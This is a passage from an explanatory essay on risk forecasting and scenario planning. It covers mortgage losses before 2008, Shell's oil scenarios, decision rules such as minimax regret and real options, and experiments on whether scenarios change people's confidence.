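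The meltdown's probability mattered so much because banks divided mortgage pools into slices that took losses in turn. Suppose a slice loses nothing until losses on the pool reach 10%, and loses everything once they reach 15%. The probability-weighted average of the five scenarios is price growth of about 5% in the first years, and at that rate the slice loses nothing. But it loses 22% of its value in the pessimistic scenario and all of it in the meltdown, so its average loss is 8.3% with the analysts' probabilities. If the meltdown's probability were 25% and the base scenario's 30%, the average loss would be 28.3%.

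Other firms made different mistakes. The worst case in one bank's report of late 2005 was house-price growth of between 0% and 5% a year, so it left out any fall in prices. The rating agency Standard & Poor's considered a severe fall, of 30% for half of the homes and 10% for the rest, but predicted losses of only 5.8%. Another bank's analysts, using the same assumptions, expected losses more than twice as large.

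A missing scenario is harder to recover from than one with too low a probability, because evidence can't make it more probable until somebody thinks of it. Suppose a run of bad housing figures is 20 times more likely in a meltdown than otherwise. After seeing those figures, someone who gave a meltdown a probability of 5% should raise it to about 51%. Someone who began at zero will stay there, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by 20, and 20 times zero is still zero.

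Analysts who knew that prices could fall were also slow to react. In its monthly updates, one bank reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and was still reporting stabilisation in March 2007. The headline in November 2007 began "UGLY!", and by May 2008 the bank expected prices to fall another 15% within a year. This fits a later model in Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny's *Neglected Risks*, in which people don't change their minds after a little bad news but change them radically after enough of it.

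A lack of data explains only part of the error. Gerardi and colleagues estimated a model using only Massachusetts records from 2000 to 2004, when almost no homeowners owed more than their homes were worth. When they gave the model the later path of house prices, it accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures on subprime purchases made in 2004 and 63% of those on purchases made in 2005. So the analysts could have worked out what a fall in prices would do, although it was harder to judge how likely a fall was.

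One crash can't prove that 5% was the wrong probability. Analysts at another of the banks noted that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, and Gerardi and colleagues accept that someone in early 2005 could have believed that they would not fall substantially. But those figures were not adjusted for inflation, and adjusted prices had fallen many times. Gunter Löffler, a finance professor, argues that risk managers either failed to use traditional risk models or were overruled, and that the models were not to blame for the surprise. Even if 5% was reasonable, it was a mistake to treat a one-in-twenty chance of such a large loss as not worth discussing.

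### The cost of preparing for disaster

People can also give too much weight to disasters, particularly vivid ones. Participants at the forecasting congress in Istanbul rated a forecast more than three times as probable when it included an invasion of Poland. A company that writes a detailed account of its own collapse may overestimate the danger in the same way.

Markets sometimes seem to do this after a shock. LTCM had sold protection against large swings in share prices. Rosenfeld explains that selling it at a typical price amounted to betting that the market would move by less than about 1% a day. During the crisis, the price of five-year protection implied daily moves of 3% to 4%, and after the rescue it fell back to between 1% and 1.5%. Anyone who bought at the peak paid a great deal for protection against a disaster that did not happen. The price was high partly because traders expected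 LTCM to have to abandon its positions, and not only because of exaggerated fear.

Protection usually costs money even in calm times. According to Lleo and Ziemba, in *How to lose money in derivatives*, people who sell insurance or options typically make small profits most of the time but risk large losses. The buyers pay for those profits. Suppose an investor with $100 in shares can buy cover that repays any loss beyond 20%. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 17.1%, the cover will pay her about 55 cents a year on average, and nothing in 13 years out of 14. If it costs $1 a year, she loses an average of 45 cents a year on it. If she expects her shares to earn $3 a year more than a savings account, that is 15% of the extra gain. The cover would be worth more if extreme losses were more common than the bell curve implies, but someone who believed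 the finance chiefs' ranges would think it almost worthless.

Avoiding risky investments altogether also has drawbacks. Rosenfeld says that LTCM's average investor earned 19% a year, even including the collapse, and that only ten investors lost money. This was partly because the fund had forced investors to take back much of their money in 1997. The Working Group likewise warned that policies to make defaults extremely unlikely could do harm if they disrupted useful trading.

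Whether protection is worth its price depends largely on what a loss would do to the buyer. An investor who has not borrowed and won't need the money for 20 years can withstand a 20% fall, and may sensibly decide not to spend the dollar on protection. A fund that has borrowed 24 times its own capital would lose all of that capital long before prices fell by 20%, so it needs to borrow less.

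## How scenario planning works

Scenario planning is a method for showing decision-makers futures they have overlooked. A company writes several accounts of how the world around it might change, then checks how each of its options would turn out in each scenario.

### From weapons to oil

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, began using "scenario" as a formal term in the late 1950s, according to the European Environment Agency. They described different states of the world and asked how rival weapons or strategies would perform in them. Herman Kahn, a physicist who left RAND in 1961, set up the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. Shell was an early client (Turnbull, 2022, *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*).

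French thinkers, including Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, developed a similar practice at about the same time. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) explain that the Americans came to emphasise how probable each future was, while the French emphasised what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew of both approaches but adopted neither, and their first requirement was that a scenario be plausible.

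Shell turned to scenarios because its forecasts were failing. In 1965 it had introduced a computerised planning system that projected existing trends six years ahead. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), in a 1967 exercise at the Hudson Institute Kahn led two of Shell's planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, through possible worlds up to the year 2000. Wack joined the London planning team in 1971, and *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes what the team did next.

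Shell's first four scenarios included a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, a long slump, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. They covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but Shell's managers did not know how to use them. The planners then studied the oil producers one by one. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, which gave it a reason to raise prices and perhaps cut production. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both large reserves and enough use for the money to pump as much oil as Western countries expected to buy. The planners concluded that a disruption was close to inevitable, but they could not tell when it would come or how governments would react.

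In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six new scenarios. Three began with a supply disruption in 1975, and the other three assumed there would be enough oil. The second group was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for money they didn't need, and no war or accident, since there would be no spare capacity to replace lost supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each region. Even with only three regions, the chance of success in all of them would have been under 3%, assuming the outcomes were independent.

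### What Shell anticipated before 1973

Shell's planners foresaw that power would shift to the oil producers. The disruption came in October 1973, about two years earlier than in their scenarios, and was larger than they had allowed for. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, had guessed $10 to $12, and recalls that the actual rise was in line with what he expected. A January 1971 Shell study with "probabilistic" in its title had apparently included no price above $2.75 by 1975. Two years of work on scenarios had therefore more than doubled the top of Shell's range, but the actual price still exceeded it.

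A company can also foresee a crisis without preparing for it. After the 1972 presentations, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He made the 1973 scenarios more pointed, and says that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. Schoemaker and Phadnis write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025) that Shell ignored its first scenarios because the small group of planners who wrote them had involved too few senior leaders.

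Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains of billions of dollars, by leading the company to sell refineries and other installations or not replace them. Checking this would require knowing what Shell would have done without scenarios. Its rivals had also seen much of the same danger. A BP study foresaw that OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, would restrict supply, and other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. They found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies.

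Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell's strategy. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they had much effect on its operations, while Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show they did influence the company. Jefferson reports that the early work on coal and nuclear power led Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, a costly investment that it gave up in 1981. One company's experience, described largely by its own planners, isn't enough to show whether scenarios improve decisions or make people less overconfident.

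### Writing the scenarios

Suppose an electricity company has to decide whether to build new power stations to supply data centres. It should begin its scenario planning with that decision, because managers tend to ignore scenarios that don't address their own concerns. Joseph Jaworski spent his first six months as head of Shell's scenario team interviewing more than 100 executives for three or four hours each.

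The planners then list the forces that could change the result. Schoemaker and Phadnis suggest looking at political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal developments. For the electricity company, the forces might include demand for computing, the efficiency of computer chips, planning rules, gas prices and interest rates.

They then separate what is already determined from what is still uncertain. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which makes floods almost certain at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. The electricity company may know when its old power stations will close and which data centres are nearly finished, but it doesn't know how many of the proposed ones will open. Wack thought that mistakes at this stage usually come from poor observation, not poor reasoning. For instance, the company might count one data centre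 twice because the developer had applied for power at two sites.

Planners have to combine the uncertain forces into a few scenarios. In the most common method, they choose the two most important uncertainties and give each two outcomes, which makes four combinations. Wack tried this at Shell's French company, using the availability of natural gas and the possible opening of France's oil market as the two uncertainties. He found that it led only to obvious and conflicting strategies, although it helped the planners ask better questions. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, this two-axis method was never central to Shell's approach, and people associate it with Shell because Peter Schwartz, a former head of its scenario team, later promoted it at a consultancy. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) lists more than two dozen other techniques. Wack's team drew some of its scenarios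 as a river that splits into branches, which suits cases where one event, such as a shortage, determines what can follow.

The electricity company may call its scenarios high, medium and low demand, but each needs to explain what causes that demand and what else changes with it. Wack thought scenarios that only gave high and low figures for one quantity were no help to decision makers. A summary of his principles by Futurescreening (2015) explains that in the real world a single variable never moves alone. In the low-demand scenario, investors might lose patience with technology companies, developers might cancel their projects, and lenders might then charge the electricity company more just as its sales fall short of expectations.

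Finally, the planners write the accounts and use numbers to check that each is consistent. Wack later decided that six scenarios had been far too many and that they should have had memorable names. By the mid-1970s Shell commonly used three, but this tempted managers to treat the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 Shell normally used two. Wack also recommended including one scenario close to what managers already expect, because people who don't recognise their own view in any of them may reject the whole set.

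### Testing the options

The electricity company can build all the power stations now, build them in stages, or wait. The table gives its profit in millions of dollars. It also gives the average profit for two sets of probabilities, listed in the order high, medium and low demand.

| Option | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand | Average at 70/20/10% | Average at 40/30/30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
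| Build fully | 300 | 50 | −250 | 195 | 60 |
| Build in stages | 180 | 70 | −40 | 136 | 81 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who planned only for high demand would build everything, expecting a profit of $300 million instead of $180 million. Building everything also has the highest average profit if the chance of high demand is 70%. If that chance is 40% and the other two scenarios have a 30% chance each, building in stages is better on average.

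Building in stages is the robust option here, meaning that it does acceptably in all three scenarios. It makes good money in two and loses $40 million in the third. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the company, but many firms that could absorb it could not survive losing $250 million. Some choices are easier, and Schoemaker and Phadnis call them "no regret" moves. For example, if the company has to replace an old power line whatever happens to data centres, it can go ahead without deciding which scenario to believe.

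Without probabilities, one way to choose is to look at the worst result of each option and pick the least bad. This rule would tell the company to wait, because waiting never loses money, even though it would miss a profit of $300 million if demand were high. Minimax regret is a less timid rule. The regret of an option in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result available in that scenario. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

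| Option | Regret if demand is high | Regret if medium | Regret if low | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fully | 0 | 20 | 250 | 250 |
| Build in stages | 120 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Wait | 300 | 70 | 0 | 300 |

Building in stages is again the best choice. Shell's planners also used regret, though less formally. In 1973 they wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came 5 and 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Five years was a typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, and 15 was a typical time to pay it off.

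A weakness of minimax regret is that adding a bad option can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes building twice as many power stations, which would earn $450 million if demand is high but lose $100 million if it is medium and $500 million if it is low. The largest regret from building in stages is now $270 million, because the company could have earned $450 million instead of $180 million. The largest regret from the original full plan is still $250 million, so a company following the rule would now choose that plan, although nothing about either plan has changed. The rule also gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one, so planners have to choose carefully which scenarios and options to include.

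### Building in stages and waiting to learn

Building in stages costs the company $120 million in the high-demand scenario, perhaps because it pays builders to return and loses some early sales. But it saves the company $210 million if demand is low, because the company can stop. Economists call the right to expand, delay or stop a project a real option, after financial options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell something later. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a company paying a small amount to start, waiting until some of the uncertainty clears, and then committing more money or pulling out.

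The company might also keep a choice open by signing a contract to sell any surplus electricity, or by sharing the project with a partner. Wack thought that discovering options like these was a more important purpose of scenarios in the long run than protecting against risk, according to a passage quoted in Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019). A company that had planned only for high demand might not have thought of building in stages.

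The table shows zero for waiting because it treats waiting as never building. In practice, the company could wait a year, see how demand develops and then choose. If it could learn the level of demand at no cost, it would build fully if demand was high, build in stages if it was medium and build nothing if it was low. With probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for high, medium and low demand, the company would earn an average of $224 million, which is $29 million more than if it built everything now. With probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, it would earn an average of $141 million, which is $60 million more than if it started building in stages now.

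Now suppose that waiting a year would cost the company a fifth of its eventual profit because some customers would go elsewhere. With probabilities of 70/20/10, it would earn an average of $179 million by waiting and $195 million by building everything now, so it should build now. With probabilities of 40/30/30, it would earn an average of $113 million by waiting and $81 million by starting in stages now, so it should wait.

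A manager who was certain of high demand would see no value in waiting, because she would expect to learn nothing from it. Overprecision therefore makes flexible plans look like a waste of money. But flexibility can be expensive or impossible. A company can't usefully build half of a $10 billion semiconductor factory, so it may have to make one large bet and use scenarios only to understand the risk.

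### Choosing early signs to watch

For each scenario, planners choose early signs that it is becoming more likely. The electricity company might watch how many developers pay a deposit for their power connection. Suppose the chance of few deposits by the end of the year is 10% if demand will be high, 30% if medium and 60% if low. If the company began with probabilities of 70% for high demand, 20% for medium and 10% for low, and then received few deposits, Bayes' rule would change them to about 37%, 32% and 32%. Building in stages would now earn $76 million on average, compared with $47 million for building fully, so this one sign would be enough to change the plan.

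The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, has used a formal process for monitoring signals. Every quarter, 15 experts rated about 100 signals for relevance and then discussed the top 20 to 30 with managers. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that the system detected a slowdown in companies' use of radio identification tags, so the agency could adjust its logistics plans sooner.

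People can still misread the signs. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a submarine captain heard explosions and thought someone was blasting a new road to Honolulu. If the electricity company writes down in advance that few deposits would count against building in full, its managers should find it harder to explain a low number away later, the way Tetlock's experts explained away their failed forecasts. A sign that fits none of the scenarios may mean that one is missing. Shell, like many others, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

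### Searching for futures in which a plan fails

Planners can write only a few scenarios by hand, and they may miss the combination of events that would ruin their plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method at RAND called robust decision making, which uses a computer to search for such combinations. Planners start with a proposed plan and a model of how its results depend on uncertain factors. The computer simulates the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors, and the planners use statistical software to look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again.

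A small version needs only two factors, cost overruns and demand. Suppose the electricity company budgets $500 million to build everything, costs may overrun by 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, and a loss of more than $100 million would bankrupt it. With three levels of demand, that makes 18 futures. If the company builds fully, it goes bankrupt in eight of them: all six with low demand, and the two with medium demand and an overrun of at least 40%. If it builds in stages, spending $500 million, $300 million or $100 million for high, medium or low demand, it loses at most $90 million, so it survives in all 18.

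The three original scenarios did not show that medium demand could be dangerous. The company could now look for a builder willing to bear any overrun above 30%, which would remove two of the eight failures. To deal with the other six, it might ask data-centre developers to pay a large fee if they cancel. But eight failures out of 18 don't amount to a 44% chance of bankruptcy, because the 18 futures may not be equally likely.

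The search can only find failures that the model allows for. Shell built a detailed model of the world energy market for its 2007 scenarios, but within a few years at least three major events did not fit it: the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom, and Germany's decision to speed up its move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Wilkinson and Kupers warn that such models are expensive to build and hard to change, and that people can trust their calculations so much that they overlook what was left out. But Shell's planners had also used the model to trace the effects of a deep recession, which made their recession scenarios more credible when they presented them within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

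### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Planners in Shell's tradition refuse to give scenarios probabilities because they think managers would plan only for the most likely one, returning to a single forecast. A probability can also make a scenario easy to dismiss, as when the mortgage analysts gave a housing meltdown a 5% chance and then did not discuss its consequences. Leaving out probabilities also lets managers discuss an unwelcome future without having to argue for or against it.

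The planners also doubt that anyone knows the odds. Shell had no table of past oil embargoes from which to calculate the chance of one in 1973, and Knight thought that in such cases a probability could only be an estimate. The chance that every part of a detailed scenario will come true is also close to zero, so a planner who gives "low demand" a probability of 10% must mean all the futures that broadly resemble that scenario.

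Decision analysts, whose field Howard Raiffa helped to found, reply that a choice between plans relies on probabilities even if nobody writes them down. The electricity company should build everything if the probabilities of its three scenarios are 70/20/10, and build in stages if they are 40/30/30, so either choice treats some probabilities as more reasonable than others. If its managers never discuss the probabilities, they may treat the scenarios as equally likely without noticing. That would favor building in stages, which would earn $70 million on average compared with $33 million for building everything, but including a scenario in the plan doesn't make it more likely. Stating probabilities also lets a company check how well calibrated its planners are over many forecasts, which it can't do if they only call a scenario "plausible".

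Shell did not strictly follow its own principle, because its planners made confident judgements about probability. Wack described the three disruption scenarios of 1972 as the most likely outcome, and his team used the exploration staff's 30% estimates to persuade managers that the "three miracles" would not happen. By 1973 the planners had dropped the scenarios with plentiful oil and were treating the disruption as certain. They were right.

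The two sides can sometimes agree by working out how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. If the chance of medium demand is 20%, the electricity company should build everything if the chance of low demand is below about 28%, and build in stages if it is higher. Two managers who put the chance of low demand at 5% and 20% can agree that building everything has the higher average profit without settling their difference. If their estimates are 20% and 40%, the difference affects the decision, and they can look for evidence about it before they commit the money.

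## What experiments show about scenarios and confidence

Scenario planners expect people to be less sure of any one future after thinking through several. Researchers have tested this since the 1980s, with conflicting results. Some people became less confident after working with scenarios, and others more confident.

### Two student experiments with opposite results

In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported two experiments on how scenarios affect the ranges people estimate. MBA students chose strategic issues and gave ranges for related quantities, such as a profit margin or a market share. Their ranges were wider after they had worked with scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

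In Kuhn and Sniezek's study *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 people forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next 50 years. Before making a forecast, they read zero, one or two scenarios of how the quantity might change. People who read any scenario were more confident than people who read none. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

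| | Schoemaker | Kuhn and Sniezek |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | MBA students | Psychology undergraduates |
| Subject | Strategic issues they chose | Social trends the researchers chose |
| Who wrote the scenarios | Participants | Researchers |
| Comparison | The same people before and after | A separate group without scenarios |
| Main result | Wider ranges | Higher confidence |

Schoemaker had no control group, so his students may have widened their ranges for reasons other than the scenarios. They had spent time thinking about the issue, were answering for a second time, and may have guessed the experiment's purpose. A group that discussed the same issues for as long without scenarios would have shown how much of the change the scenarios caused.

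The two studies also emphasised different measures. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence in a forecast from uncertainty about the possible values, and both can rise together. A sales manager who has read about a recession and a boom may decide that sales could be anywhere from 10 to 45 units a day, and still feel surer than before that 29 is the best single guess. Kuhn and Sniezek found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty, but a second scenario did not reduce their confidence.

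Another explanation is that people take scenarios more seriously when they write them themselves. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed that researchers had supplied the scenarios in the studies where confidence rose, and participants had written their own in the studies where it fell. The studies differed in other ways too, so this is only a clue. But it fits what happened at Shell, where managers ignored the first scenarios, which a small group of planners had written without them.

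### Disregarding the worst case

Even people who write their own pessimistic scenario may not use it when they make a prediction. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to choose an assignment due within three weeks and describe how they would complete it. Some described the best case, some the worst case and some a realistic case. All of the students then predicted when they would actually finish.

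The students' realistic scenarios were much like the best cases. They included an average of 0.5 problems, such as a computer crash, compared with 5.9 in the worst cases. Yet students who had just written worst-case scenarios did not predict a significantly later finish than the others. Across all three groups, nobody expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. The average student expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline and finished almost exactly on it.

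The students had some reason to discount the worst case, because it was too pessimistic by about as much as the best case was too optimistic. They rated its plausibility at 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for the realistic case. But in a later experiment Newby-Clark and colleagues varied how plausible the scenarios were, and people disregarded even the more plausible pessimistic ones. People did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's finishing time. This suggests that people ignore bad futures partly because they don't want to believe them, so a company might do better to have someone outside a project judge how much its worst case should change the forecast.

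### Transport experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect experienced planners by running three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, which needed advice on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies chose participants for their knowledge of the region or the industry, including company owners, transport executives and government planners.

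A few days before each of the first two workshops, the experts attending said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then sent each expert one of three or four scenarios. On the morning of the workshop, experts with the same scenario discussed what it would mean for transport. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The experts then answered the original questions again, spent the afternoon comparing results from all the scenarios, and answered the questions a third time.

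At the first workshop, held at a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed, but experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgements both before and after seeing the scenarios. At the second, held at an ocean port, average confidence was 81.1% before the experts saw any scenarios and 81.4% at the end of the day. About 70% of the individual judgements had changed, but the increases and decreases in confidence nearly cancelled out.

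The changes tended to match the group's view of each investment. After the experts at the port had worked with one scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about investments their group found useful had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For investments the group found wasteful, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Some agreement was likely anyway, because each expert's own votes counted towards what the group found useful.

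The most confident experts changed their judgements least often. About 36% of the judgements that experts had made with complete certainty at the port, or high certainty at the transport department, changed after one scenario, compared with more than 70% of the other judgements. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that these experts may have discounted a scenario that contradicted their view of the future. The form of the question may also explain part of the gap, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain.

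The workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. People often answer the same question slightly differently on different days, especially when they choose among seven levels of confidence, so some judgements would have changed even without the scenarios.

It is also hard to say whether confidence should have fallen. An expert who learns that a railway would be useful in all the scenarios has good reason to be surer of it. Another who learns that a new port would be useful in only one should be less sure. Their average confidence could stay the same while both became better calibrated, but nobody can check whether they did until much of the 30 years has passed.

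### Why the probabilities can add up to more than 100%

Scenarios can also make too many futures seem likely. Tetlock asked experts to imagine different ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to Econlib (2006).

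Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada will stay together and a 20% chance that it will break up (these numbers are invented). She then thinks through four separate ways it could break up. In one, Quebec leaves and the eastern provinces stay with Ontario. In another, Alberta moves closer to the United States. Each seems plausible, so she gives them 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%. These add up to 45%, more than twice her original 20% for a breakup of any kind. If she leaves the chance of Canada staying together at 80%, her total is 125%.

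She makes this mistake because she judges each story by how coherent it is and does not lower the probabilities of the others to account for it. Tetlock wrote that it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte explains that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse, as did scenarios about change rather than continuity. The effect was greater for specialists than for people outside the field, and greater for foxes than for hedgehogs, who dismissed many of the unfamiliar futures that foxes were willing to take seriously.

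When Tetlock pointed out that the totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original probabilities, while foxes tended to keep the relative sizes from the exercise. If the expert in the example did what the foxes did, she would divide each probability by 1.25. Her probabilities would add up to 100% again, but the vivid stories would still have raised her estimate of the chance of a break-up from 20% to 36%.

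Working through scenarios led the experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte describes the evidence that scenarios reduced accuracy as limited, and two topics are too few to show that they usually do. Scenarios did reduce hindsight bias. When experts considered what else could have happened under past conditions, they remembered their own forecasts more accurately, though still not perfectly.

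Whether it helps to raise people's estimates of how likely unusual futures are depends on whether those estimates were too low. Schoemaker argued that scenarios may work by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. Tetlock's experts already overestimated the probability of change, so the scenario exercise made their estimates less accurate. Finance chiefs in the Duke survey had the opposite problem, because their narrow ranges implied that a crash was almost impossible. If a vivid story about a crash led a finance chief to think one was more likely, her estimate would probably be more accurate, even if the story was a poor reason to change it.

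*Better forecasting*, by Collins, describes scenario training in a later forecasting tournament. The training took less than an hour a year and taught people to consider best and worst cases and to check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%.

### A best case and a worst case beside the sales figures

Managers who forecast sales usually have both past figures and stories about what might happen next. In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested how people combine the two. They showed 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, gave the probability that it would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. Some saw only the figures, while others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario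 for each product, worded mildly or strongly. One pessimistic scenario described a dispute with a supplier of a key part.

The researchers had generated the figures at random around an average of 125 units, so they knew the best forecast for every product. They could also work out how much variation each student expected. For instance, a student who forecasts 140 units and puts an 80% chance on demand between 133 and 147 implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 units.

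| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Implied standard deviation when the truth was 12.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Implied standard deviation when the truth was 25 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Expected total sales from their production plans, units | 665 | 628 | 643 |

All three groups of students were badly overconfident, and the small differences between their implied standard deviations were not statistically significant. The students expected almost the same variation for volatile products as for steady ones. Students with scenarios made less accurate forecasts, which led to worse production decisions. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with a computer's and adjusted the plans to use full production capacity, the groups' decisions no longer differed significantly.

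Students who read scenarios reacted more strongly to last week's demand than students who did not. The ideal forecaster would have ignored how far that demand was from the average, because the difference was only chance. For the steadier products, each extra unit of demand last week raised the forecast by about 1.1 units among students without scenarios and about 1.5 units among those with them. The researchers think that students paid attention to the scenario that matched last week's demand, such as the optimistic one after a good week, and discounted the other.

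The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage. Demand was random, so a student who allowed for the supplier dispute was bound to do worse, whereas a real dispute might well have reduced sales. But this disadvantage can't explain why the scenarios failed to make students less overconfident. The students rated the scenarios about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that two separate groups could each work on one scenario before anyone decides how much to produce, so that neither scenario is ignored.

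Reading both scenarios can also change how people interpret each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand and a stock-market index, assuming that either a best case or a worst case would come true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although a forecast for the worst case should not depend on whether someone has read the best case. A company that used these two forecasts as the ends of a range would get a wider range because of the contrast between the scenarios, even though its staff knew no more about demand.

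### Stock analysts' bull and bear cases

Since January 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley has required its share analysts to value each company in a favourable "bull" scenario, an unfavourable "bear" scenario and a base scenario. One measure of the spread is the difference between the bull and bear values as a percentage of their midpoint. For a share valued at $190 in the bull case and $95 in the bear case, it is 67%. The spread should be larger for riskier companies.

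Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016), in *Can Analysts Assess Fundamental Risk and Valuation Uncertainty?*, found that wider ranges in analysts' valuations were associated with riskier businesses, larger long-run valuation errors in either direction, and larger changes in the companies' underlying performance. When one side of an analyst's range was longer than the other, the later errors tended to be lopsided too. The analysts could therefore tell which companies were harder to value, while professional economists forecasting growth more than a year ahead were worse at judging how uncertain their forecasts were.

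A spread can be informative and still be much too narrow. Suppose an analyst's bull and bear cases are 10% above and below the base case for one company and 20% for another, and the shares end up 30% and 60% away from their base cases. The analyst correctly judged the second company to be twice as risky, but both outcomes fell far outside their ranges. Researchers also can't check the calibration of analysts who attach no probability to the range.

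Joos, who teaches at the business school INSEAD, goes further in the INSEAD Knowledge article *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts*, writing that scenarios made analysts more accurate and less optimistic. But the article also says that analysts' base cases remained too optimistic throughout the study period, 2007 to 2010. The study examined reports that contained scenarios, so it could not show what the same analysts would have forecast without them.

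Like the students who wrote about everything that could delay their assignments, analysts who write a bear case may still give it too little weight. Suppose two analysts both value a share at $60 in the bear case and $140 in the bull case, but one sets a target price of $100 and the other $130. The second analyst gives the bear case less weight. *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Piotroski and Joos, 2015) found that when analysts expected a share to rise, target prices closer to the bull case predicted lower returns and more disappointing valuations.

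Hashim and Strong, in *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?*, compared reports with and without bull and bear cases, using 7,692 reports from 2008 and 2009. They measured error as the gap between the target price and the actual price at the end of the forecast period, as a share of the price when the report came out. Among analysts who sometimes gave bull and bear cases, the error was 24.0 percentage points lower for companies where they did so than for companies where they did not. But analysts who never gave such cases also did better on the first group, by 12.4 points, so those companies were probably easier to value. That leaves a difference of 11.6 points. The average error for reports with the two cases was 48.9%, and by this estimate it would have been 60.5% without them.

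Hashim and Strong's study is the best evidence that scenarios can improve a central forecast, but it is not a randomised trial. They matched reports on many characteristics of the companies and analysts, and comparing reports by the same analyst removes lasting differences in skill but not differences in effort. An analyst who spends an extra week on a company may produce both a careful bear case and a more accurate target price. Morgan Stanley supplied 75% of the reports with bull and bear cases, although the result held without its reports. Hashim and Strong measured accuracy, so their study cannot show whether the analysts became less certain.

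### Choosing more flexible plans

In their third workshop, at a federal transport agency, Phadnis and colleagues studied experts' choices rather than their confidence. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports, 27 experts chose one of four strategies. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure before choosing projects.

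The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50% of the time after working through them. Choices of the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%, while the increase for the most flexible one, from 7% to 11%, was not quite statistically significant. These figures come from 351 pairs of answers, but each expert gave 13 of them, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs would be. The questionnaire also pointed out how flexible each strategy was, and the experts may have concluded that the exercise was meant to favour flexibility.

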